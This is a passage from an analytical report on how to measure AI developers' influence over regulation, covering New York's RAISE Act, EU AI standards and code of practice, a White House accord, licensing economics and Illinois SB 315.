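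Comparing requests with the final text misses deletions, because a deleted passage leaves nothing to match. The removal of uniform pricing was one of Anthropic's clearest successes, but no search of the final text could find it. At least five of the company's 15 requests were mainly for deletions. The analyst can partly fix this by listing every passage that disappeared between drafts and checking who had asked for its removal. That still misses omissions, where a firm persuades a sponsor never to write a clause.

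### New York's RAISE Act

The final text of the RAISE Act moved towards another law instead of towards one firm's letter. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

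The provisions below come mainly from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Distilled models (small models trained to mimic large ones) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
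| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 50, or $1 billion | 50, or $1 billion |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million and $3 million |
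| Fees on developers | None | None | Large developers pay for a new state office |

The first six rows cover provisions on which New York and California had differed. New York fully adopted California's version of four of them. On fines, it closed the whole gap for a first violation and 93% of the gap for later violations, which shrank from $29 million to $2 million. The ordinary deadline for incident reports did not change. If each row is weighted equally, New York's text moved about 83% of the way to SB 53.

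Some of these changes made the law stricter. Halving the number of casualties required widens its definition of serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments also removed wording that would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Other changes relaxed the law. The revenue test narrows the group of large developers with additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The clearest relaxations were the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models and the much lower fines.

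### Developers, investors and sponsors in New York

The people involved wanted different things:

- The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted stronger duties. When Bores introduced the bill, he listed four aims: a safety plan, a third-party review of it, protection for employees who flag risks, and disclosure of major incidents.
- Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState reports that she had threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it.
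- Technology companies opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). But Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, and OpenAI had accepted it.
- Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz favoured lighter regulation and helped fund a super PAC, one of whose affiliates spent money against Bores.

An analyst can't place "the technology industry" on a scale. Treating SB 53 as a stand-in for what Anthropic and OpenAI wanted would give both companies a score of 83%, but a developer that liked SB 53 and never contacted anyone in New York would get the same score, as would Hochul, who proposed using the Californian text. The stand-in also assumes that the companies liked everything in SB 53, including the lower casualty threshold, though OpenAI had said only that it could tolerate the law.

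The result looks different for an investor that wanted no state law. The amendments were a partial success compared with the bill as passed, since they removed the release ban and cut the fines, but the investor still lost compared with the position before June 2025, when New York had no such law.

Both sides used the outcome to make a point about lobbying. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), calls the law a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after industry pressure conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The order of events is consistent with companies having persuaded the governor, but also with the governor having wanted two large states to have similar laws when a finished text was available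 from California. Choosing between these explanations requires documents from the negotiations rather than a better score.

### What never reached the vote

A comparison that starts from the bill as passed misses provisions that were removed earlier. The RAISE Act as introduced required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed both provisions before the June vote. Bores's office said existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, so removing it may have made little difference. The final law achieves two of Bores's four original aims, the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents. That gives him, as the bill's sponsor, a score of 50%, which is useful to compare with any score for the firms.

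The final report of California's working group recommended third-party assessments, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them. If developers had persuaded legislators to leave audits out of every draft, comparing the drafts with the final laws would not reveal that influence. An analyst can reduce this problem by listing possible provisions from expert reports, sponsors' memos and earlier bills such as SB 1047, then checking who opposed each one that is missing. Legislators may still have had their own reasons for an omission, such as a shortage of qualified auditors.

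Some provisions left out of a rule return in later bills. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill that would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, and the New York State Senate (2026) sent it to its technology committee. So a firm's score on the content of safety plans could still change.

### Scoring five or six firms that disagree

An average across developers can hide the movement the analyst is looking for. Suppose one developer wants a 2 on audits, another wants an 8, and the text moves from 5 to 3. The text's distance from the first developer's position falls by 67% and its distance from the second's rises by 67%, so the average change is zero. With only a few firms, an analyst can give each its own row and keep a separate column for requests they all share.

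Provisions on which developers disagree are worth examining first. If the text moves towards one firm's position and away from that of another firm with similar expertise and resources, general sympathy for the industry can't explain the change. The bill's sponsor may already have agreed with the first firm, so the analyst should check what the sponsor said before either firm wrote in.

With so few firms, the remedies that work are to use requests with known dates, recalculate the score from more than one starting text, and compare it with the scores of silent firms, sponsors and public interest groups. An analyst can do all of this for a single bill. If Anthropic gains 53% from SB 1047 and a startup association that asked for different things gains 50%, Anthropic's score is not evidence of special treatment. If the association gains only 10%, the next step is to find out who drafted the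 provisions they disagreed on.

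## Influence inside standards committees, codes of practice and voluntary agreements

Standards, codes of practice and voluntary agreements leave less of a public record than laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose bills and amendments are published. Company staff may also help write these documents.

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. JTC 21's official scope, as listed in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering whether to adopt standards from its international counterpart,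 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

### How a standard is made

| Step | What happens | Where a firm can act | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee agrees on a topic and scope | Offer an existing text as the starting point | Who proposed it, and whose text came first |
| Working group | Experts draft by consensus under a convenor, and an editor keeps the text | Send experts and volunteer for posts | Seats, attendance, convenor and editor posts |
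| Comments | Experts and national bodies propose changes | Submit wording | Contributions submitted, share accepted |
| Enquiry and vote | National bodies consult the public, then vote | Join several national committees | Seats on those committees, votes |
| Assessment | The European Commission accepts or refuses the standard | Lobby the Commission | Changes the Commission demands |

SC 42 follows similar steps, except that no government has to approve the result. In both systems, the experts in a working group speak for themselves, but national bodies cast the votes. Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee", and a company with offices in several countries can join more than one of these committees.

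The best evidence for the comment step is the form on which national bodies submit their comments. For each comment, it lists the clause, the proposed wording, whether the point is technical or editorial, and the committee's response. Suppose a company makes 28 comments that only fix grammar or layout and 12 technical ones, and the committee accepts all 28 but only two of the 12. The company's overall acceptance rate is 75%, but its rate on technical comments is 17%. A consumer group with four of its ten technical comments accepted did better on substance, at 40%. The form normally names a country rather than a company, so an analyst also needs to know who wrote each comment.

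Changes in procedure can remove votes that researchers could use to measure influence. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their delayed AI standards by letting a small group of experts finish some drafts and by allowing publication after a successful enquiry, without a separate final vote. Under that procedure, membership of the small drafting group matters more than a seat on the full committee.

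In the United States, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance after asking for comments, and nobody votes on it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, also tests developers' models by agreement with them. The useful indicators of influence are therefore comments, testing agreements and changes between drafts. NIST has also begun preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards bodies. A developer that helped with a zero draft would have influenced the standard before any committee met, and a list of committee members wouldn't show that influence.

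### Which indicators predict the adopted text

Researchers have tested some of these indicators on telephone and internet standards, where public archives hold thousands of proposals. In *An Empirical Study on the Determinants of Essential Patent Claims in Compatibility Standards*, Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) studied patents for a mobile phone standard. They found that a company's involvement in the standards process predicted whether it claimed a patent was essential to the standard better than the patent's technical merit did. Because these were the companies' own claims, the study is only indirect evidence of influence over the standard's text.

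Aija Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) found that companies contributed more to new mobile specifications if they belonged to industry consortia outside the standards committee and had connections with other members of those consortia. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An analyst should therefore record membership of such groups alongside committee seats.

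Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack came closest to isolating a cause in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, announced new proposals by email. When it received unusually many, the emails replaced some authors' names with "et al.", so the researchers could compare proposals by prominent authors whose names were shown with those whose names were hidden. The visible names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had passed an earlier screening and received closer scrutiny.

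These studies support measuring influence by activity, outside ties and personal standing rather than by counting seats. Their findings may not apply well to safety standards, because most phone companies want their phones to work together, while AI developers may not want a demanding safety test.

### A standard that JTC 21 didn't adopt

A dispute over quality management tested how much influence editors have in JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them described a "big push" from large US technology companies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European item.

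The push failed. The European Commission found that the international standard defines risk as risk to an organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21's members agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest. The result, EN 18286:2026, was the first harmonised standard to take effect under the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

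Holding the editor's post in both committees therefore didn't get the international standard adopted, but it may still have helped Microsoft in smaller ways. The line-by-line method made the international text the starting point, and a clause-by-clause comparison of the two standards would show how much of it remained. The dispute also delayed the work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had wanted the delay. It could also have come from disagreement among committee members, without any of them trying to stall. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force to conflicts of interest that arose as the internet became commercial.

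The text a committee starts from matters in other cases too. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to international ones. Of seven international standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Measuring influence only from JTC 21's first meeting on a topic would miss the choices SC 42 had already made.

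### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of committee members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from naming each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added some whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies described as members. It found 143 people:

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
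| Company employees | 54 | 38% |
| Consultants | 24 | 17% |
| Academics and think-tank staff | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's figure of 55% combines company employees with consultants. The group argues that consultants don't have to disclose whom they represent, and that some large companies pay them for a voice in countries where the companies have no office. That is a good reason to list consultants separately, but it doesn't show that all 24 spoke for industry. A consultant may work for a small firm, a public body or no specific client. Industry's share would be 46% if half of the consultants represented it, and 38% if none did. It is unclear whether industry had a majority, because the consultants' clients are unknown.

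National delegates are difficult to classify too. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Classifying them by employer overlooks the rule that they must present their national body's agreed position, while classifying them by country hides their link to Microsoft. It is better to record both and then examine who formed the national position. In Britain's mirror committee, two of the 89 members came from civil society, and in the Dutch one, 30 of the 52 came from industry.

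One interviewee recalled a meeting in which people from seven countries made the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. Such a group fills seven seats but is only one independent actor. But more than half of the company employees in JTC 21 worked for European firms, in fields ranging from telecoms to medical devices, and most of these firms had only one representative. White and Larsson (2025), researchers at Lund University, argue that standards emerge from conflict and compromise between interests and don't inevitably serve a single cause. Adding up all the corporate seats treats these companies as a bloc, which they may not be.

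The count also missed many people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 people, and the combined share of companies and consultants could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. With 300, the range is 26% to 78%. Consultants may be more likely than other members to advertise their membership because they use LinkedIn to find clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

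The European Commission's account changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still had a majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire JTC 21 had launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate and didn't define "independents". If that group includes self-employed consultants, the questionnaire results may largely match Corporate Europe Observatory's count of who is on the committee. That count classed 24 consultants as industry, and if all of them are reclassified, 62% of members are from outside companies.

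Better data may become available. The European Ombudsman investigated the secrecy of JTC 21's membership and minutes after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records the outcome of 27 November. The Commission has also proposed new transparency duties for standards bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. However, the Commission rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

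These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. Corporate Europe Observatory identified one current Google employee in JTC 21, four from Microsoft and two from Amazon, and named none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Even with Microsoft and Amazon included, the total is seven of 143 people, or 5%. JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, while the rules for the most capable models are in a different document.

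### The EU code of practice

Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. A developer can sign the code or show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part in the drafting, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before it began. Participants discussed each draft in working groups, and model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops that other stakeholders did not attend. The providers' share of attendance therefore depends on which meeting is counted. If 20 of 1,000 participants were model providers, they would make up 2% of the stakeholders at a full meeting and 100% of those at a provider workshop.

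Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, criticised this arrangement in April 2025. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes its conclusion that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The workshops are good evidence of better access, but showing influence also requires tracing changes in the text back to the workshops.

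The treatment of discrimination is the change that critics mention most often. The drafts and the final code dealt with it as follows.

| Version | Date | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | On the main list, limited to illegal discrimination |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Off the main list, with risks to fundamental rights in an optional one |
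| Final code | July 2025 | Off the main list, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |

The main list in the final code contains four risks that developers must assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes the code as "diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". That description fits the third draft better than the final code, which restored some of the duty. The final version is still weaker than the first, because a developer can consider discrimination and decide that it isn't a systemic risk of its model.

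The AI Act's wording could also have led drafters to take discrimination off the list without any company's input. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much simpler systems can discriminate on a large scale. However, the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights among the effects that make a risk systemic. The chairs' own priorities may also explain the removal, since Bengio had warned for years about loss of control.

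If the companies caused the change, we would expect to find that they objected to the discrimination entry in their comments on the second draft, and that the chairs had no plan to remove it before the provider workshops. If the Act's definition caused it, we would expect to find that the Commission's lawyers raised the point in writing, and that other entries that fit the definition badly were removed at the same time. Civil society groups protested against the third draft and may have influenced the partial reversal in the final code.

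Comparing drafts can't detect a provision that was weaker than the Act from the start, so each version also needs to be checked against the Act. In February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that covered possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines, as well as concerns about energy reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

### What a signature shows

The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

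A signature is weak evidence of agreement, because a company may sign a text it dislikes to avoid closer attention from the regulator. A refusal to sign does not show that a company had no influence, either. The chairs may have softened a clause in the hope of persuading Meta, which then stayed out anyway. Companies have leverage over voluntary texts that they lack over laws, since a code that nobody signs is useless to the government that commissioned it. Companies can benefit from this leverage without asking for anything if the drafters guess what each company will accept.

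The pattern of signatures can still help analysts choose which provisions to study. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it objected to those two. An analyst can check whether the copyright chapter moved towards xAI's position between drafts, and whether the safety chapter moved less.

### Tracing where a requirement came from

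Many of the code's safety duties resemble policies that developers had already written for themselves. To find out where such a requirement originated, an analyst can take these steps:

1. State the requirement narrowly. "Developers must assess risks" is too general to trace.
2. Find the earliest dated version in each developer's safety framework, in the Frontier Model Forum's papers and in official texts. Web archives help when a company has replaced an old version.
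3. Look for earlier sources outside the companies, such as academic papers, non-profit groups and other governments.
4. List the parts of each framework that officials ignored, and the official requirements that no framework contained.

The code's central duty, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework describing how they will respond as a model reaches defined levels of risk.

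| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities |
| October 2023 | The British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* describes "responsible capability scaling" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise governments at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies |
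| November 2024 | The Frontier Model Forum publishes *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and the first draft of the EU code requires a framework |

Anthropic was the first of these developers to publish such a policy, and an official text followed within six weeks. But the non-profit evaluator ARC Evals, now called METR, set out the same idea in September 2023. Looking only at the developers' documents would give Anthropic sole credit for an idea that others shared. The Frontier Model Forum's paper came out in the same month as the first EU draft, so it had little time to influence that draft. The Forum's members could have passed on the same ideas earlier, in meetings or written comments.

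The order of publication can be misleading evidence of a company's influence on an official text, as it is for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks on the code's main list. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, almost a year before the first EU draft listed persuasion and manipulation. However, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a research paper of May 2023, had already listed persuasion and manipulation among nine dangerous capabilities. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write that paper, but so did Bengio, who later helped to write the code and therefore knew of the idea before OpenAI published its framework.

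The later dates are even harder to explain as simple copying. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but the code kept manipulation three months later. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, after the code had included it. All three could have drawn on the same research, but judging influence only by who came first would imply that OpenAI influenced the EU and the EU influenced Google.

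A developer may also publish a policy because it expects a rule and wants to be ready. In that case, the prospect of the rule caused the policy, even though the policy came first. And companies publish so much that some matches are certain. If five developers' frameworks contain 20 elements each, the code could match any of up to 100 elements. To judge whether a match is surprising, an analyst can check the code against both the developer's framework and one that a university group published around the same time. If the code contains 12 of the developer's 20 elements and 11 of the university group's, the developer's early publication is not evidence of special influence.

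As with Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, an unusual number or exception is better evidence of a developer's influence than a general idea. The evidence is much stronger when that detail appears first in a developer's private comment and then, after the chairs met that developer, in the next draft. Establishing this sequence requires the comment, the draft and the date of the meeting, and the public has rarely had all three.

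### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and one page long. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
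- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Counting the companies that signed the text doesn't measure their influence over it, because the companies that promised to follow it account for 100% of the company signatures however much or little each contributed. Attendance doesn't measure influence either. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the White House meeting but didn't sign, and a guest list is not evidence of whether they affected the wording.

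Who drafted an agreement is a better indicator of influence. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that he discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and shared a draft with other executives before the meeting. Several outlets carried the story, including Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold relied on a source familiar with the matter, and NDTV credits her outlet, Semafor, so the repeated coverage isn't independent confirmation.

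If the report is right, Meta influenced the accord more directly than any developer is known to have influenced SB 53 or the EU code. It is unclear whether this influence weakened or strengthened the rules, because without the draft the White House might have announced nothing or issued something binding. A stricter alternative is conceivable because Zuckerberg reportedly helped persuade Trump in May to drop an executive order on frontier models.

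Comparing Zuckerberg's draft with the signed text, and recording who asked for each change, would reveal more than the list of signatories. So would comparing the four layers with what each company already did on 28 September. If, for example, all six already had an internal oversight team but only two had an independent board committee for safety, the promise of a team would change nothing and the promise of a committee would require four companies to act. A company that drafts a voluntary text can choose promises it already keeps, leaving its rivals to make most of the changes.

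The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to develop the standards themselves, and the accord says that governments may later write its measures into law. If a future bill repeats the four layers, an analyst can use the accord as a dated earlier source, but would need records of the companies' meetings to find out which company proposed the details.

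## Licences, audits and thresholds: measuring who gains

The White House accord may cost some signatories more than others, and a binding rule can do the same. The outcome test checks for this directly by examining who pays for a rule and whom it keeps out of the market, regardless of what firms said about it.

### What Stigler's data showed

The test goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), which lists four benefits an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complements, and price-fixing. Stigler expected firms to prefer entry control to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of them. He hypothesised more generally that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

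Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks relative to the farm population, where the average railway haul was longer, and where a larger share of highways had a good surface. All three relationships were statistically significant. Stigler's explanation was that farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railways feared them mainly on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more blatantly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

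Stigler's results on occupational licensing were weaker. For each occupation, he compared the year each state first regulated entry with the occupation's share of the workforce and the fraction of its members in large cities. He expected large, concentrated occupations to organise more easily and get licensing sooner. All nine statistically significant coefficients had the expected sign, but more than half of the coefficients weren't significant, and he called the results "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities predicted earlier licensing but size did not. Some of the data also came from the wrong years. For example, he used the characteristics of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

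### Why a gain doesn't prove capture

In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese describe Daniel Carpenter's objection that Stigler's data also fit a public-interest explanation. States with long rail hauls may have had sparser populations, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road. States may also have licensed the occupations in which customers most needed a check on quality.

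In an essay for ProMarket (2021), Carpenter adds that a neutral rule can favour older firms because the regulator has more data on them. Suppose an AI agency starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and updates its estimate after each audit. After *n* audits without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 5% for a developer with 18 clean audits and 25% for a newcomer with two. If the agency requires an estimate below 10%, it approves the established developer and makes the newcomer wait, even though neither company lobbied and both faced the same standard.

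Harmful rules can have causes other than capture. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of the European Union's purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks officials sought the lowest price and neglected the harm from delay because getting a good price was their job. An AI regulator that expected blame for accidents but not for delays could similarly write overly strict rules without any company's influence.

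Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that capture theory fits truck regulation and occupational licensing, but does not easily explain the environmental and other "social regulation" that was spreading when Stigler wrote. AI safety rules are closer in purpose to environmental rules, although a licence would also control who can enter the market.

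### Licensing frontier AI

Licensing for frontier AI would require a company to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing a sufficiently capable model. People sometimes also use the word for weaker measures.

| Measure | What the developer does | Can the state refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Applies for permission before training or release | Yes |
| Registration | Files details and pays any fee | Not if the filing is in order |
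| Mandatory audit | Has an outsider check its compliance | No |
| Voluntary certification | Meets a certifier's standard in return for a legal benefit | No, because it can operate without a certificate |

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the best-known case for licensing in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. He also said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies. Two years later, he warned senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly as protection from newcomers, it would arguably have wanted it more by then, because it had more rivals.

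In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of other measures. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could develop matching frameworks (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. This would become a licence if a developer couldn't release a model that failed, so the analyst needs to check what happens after a failed test.

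Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, because large technology companies are organised enough to shape such laws while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He would rely mostly on general law about harm, fraud and contracts. His argument is a prediction about who gains from AI laws in general, but whether a particular bill entrenches incumbents depends on its terms.

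### The June 2026 restrictions

A developer can need government permission even without a licensing law. In June 2026, the US administration required Anthropic to restrict access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions, according to Kommersant's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. While the Commerce Department's export controls kept the models offline, Anthropic in effect needed officials' agreement to offer them again. Kommersant also mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6.

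Under the outcome test, Anthropic would be the loser and any rival whose models stayed available would be a winner. But a rival could have gained customers without having asked for the restrictions. Anthropic's existing dispute with the administration is another possible explanation for the restrictions, and the reported request to OpenAI would have slowed one of the most likely winners. The episode also counts against the claim that Anthropic stood to gain from government control over AI, though a company can misjudge how a power it favours will affect it.

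Unlike the June restrictions, a formal licensing statute could set the same criteria for every applicant, set a deadline for decisions, and let companies appeal. Deciding on one company at a time without such rules leaves more room for favouritism, even if it never creates a permanent barrier to entry.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose every developer, whatever its size, has to buy a $5 million safety audit each year. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, first without and then with an exemption for companies earning $500 million or less.

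| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption shifts the heaviest burden from the smallest companies to a mid-sized company that has just crossed the threshold. That company pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the company earning $50 billion. The exemption protects start-ups but does not narrow the gap between mid-sized and very large developers.

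The threshold also penalizes growth. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales but must pay $5 million for an audit. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $25 million in extra sales to pay for the audit. Few fast-growing AI companies would hold back sales for that reason, but a company near the threshold might delay a merger.

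Real audit costs would probably rise somewhat with size, because a large developer has more models and staff to examine. If the audit cost $5 million plus 0.05% of revenue, it would take about 1.05% of the mid-sized company's revenue and 0.06% of the largest company's. The mid-sized company's share would then be about 18 times the largest company's, down from 100 times.

Stigler would have expected regulation to favour small companies somewhat, because he argued that politics gives them more influence than the market does. His example was US oil import quotas, which were set at 11.4% of daily oil consumption for the smallest refiners and 3.8% for the largest. However, he described this pattern as typical of industries with numerous firms, and frontier AI has very few.

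### Illinois SB 315

This arithmetic is relevant to an actual law, Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duties to publish a safety framework and have an annual independent audit begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds as California's SB 53. A "frontier developer" must exceed 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The version the Senate passed counts the revenue of companies under common control, so Google couldn't avoid the law by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

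The revenue exemption is partial. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But it is exempt from the audit even if investors have given it billions of dollars for computing, because the threshold is based on revenue, not funding. A laboratory with a powerful model and no product could therefore avoid the audit.

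The developer chooses the auditor, which must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

The developer pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the audit's results. An auditor has only five or six likely customers, so it could still fear losing one. If it had five clients of equal size, losing one to another auditor would cut its income by 20%.

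Large developers also pay fees, which Levi and colleagues describe as "pro rata", to cover the state's costs. How much each developer pays depends on how those costs are divided. Suppose the state spends $3 million a year and the law covers five developers with revenue of $50 billion each and one with revenue of just over $500 million. The smallest developer would pay $500,000 if the six shared the costs equally, but about $6,000 if they shared them in proportion to revenue.

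The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit really cost $5 million, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the fine. The law's cost to developers therefore depends partly on whether they comply for other reasons, such as reputation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, which covers them, as IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* notes. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Dougherty reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. At the signing, Pritzker said that many in Washington were captive to interests that profit from having no regulation.

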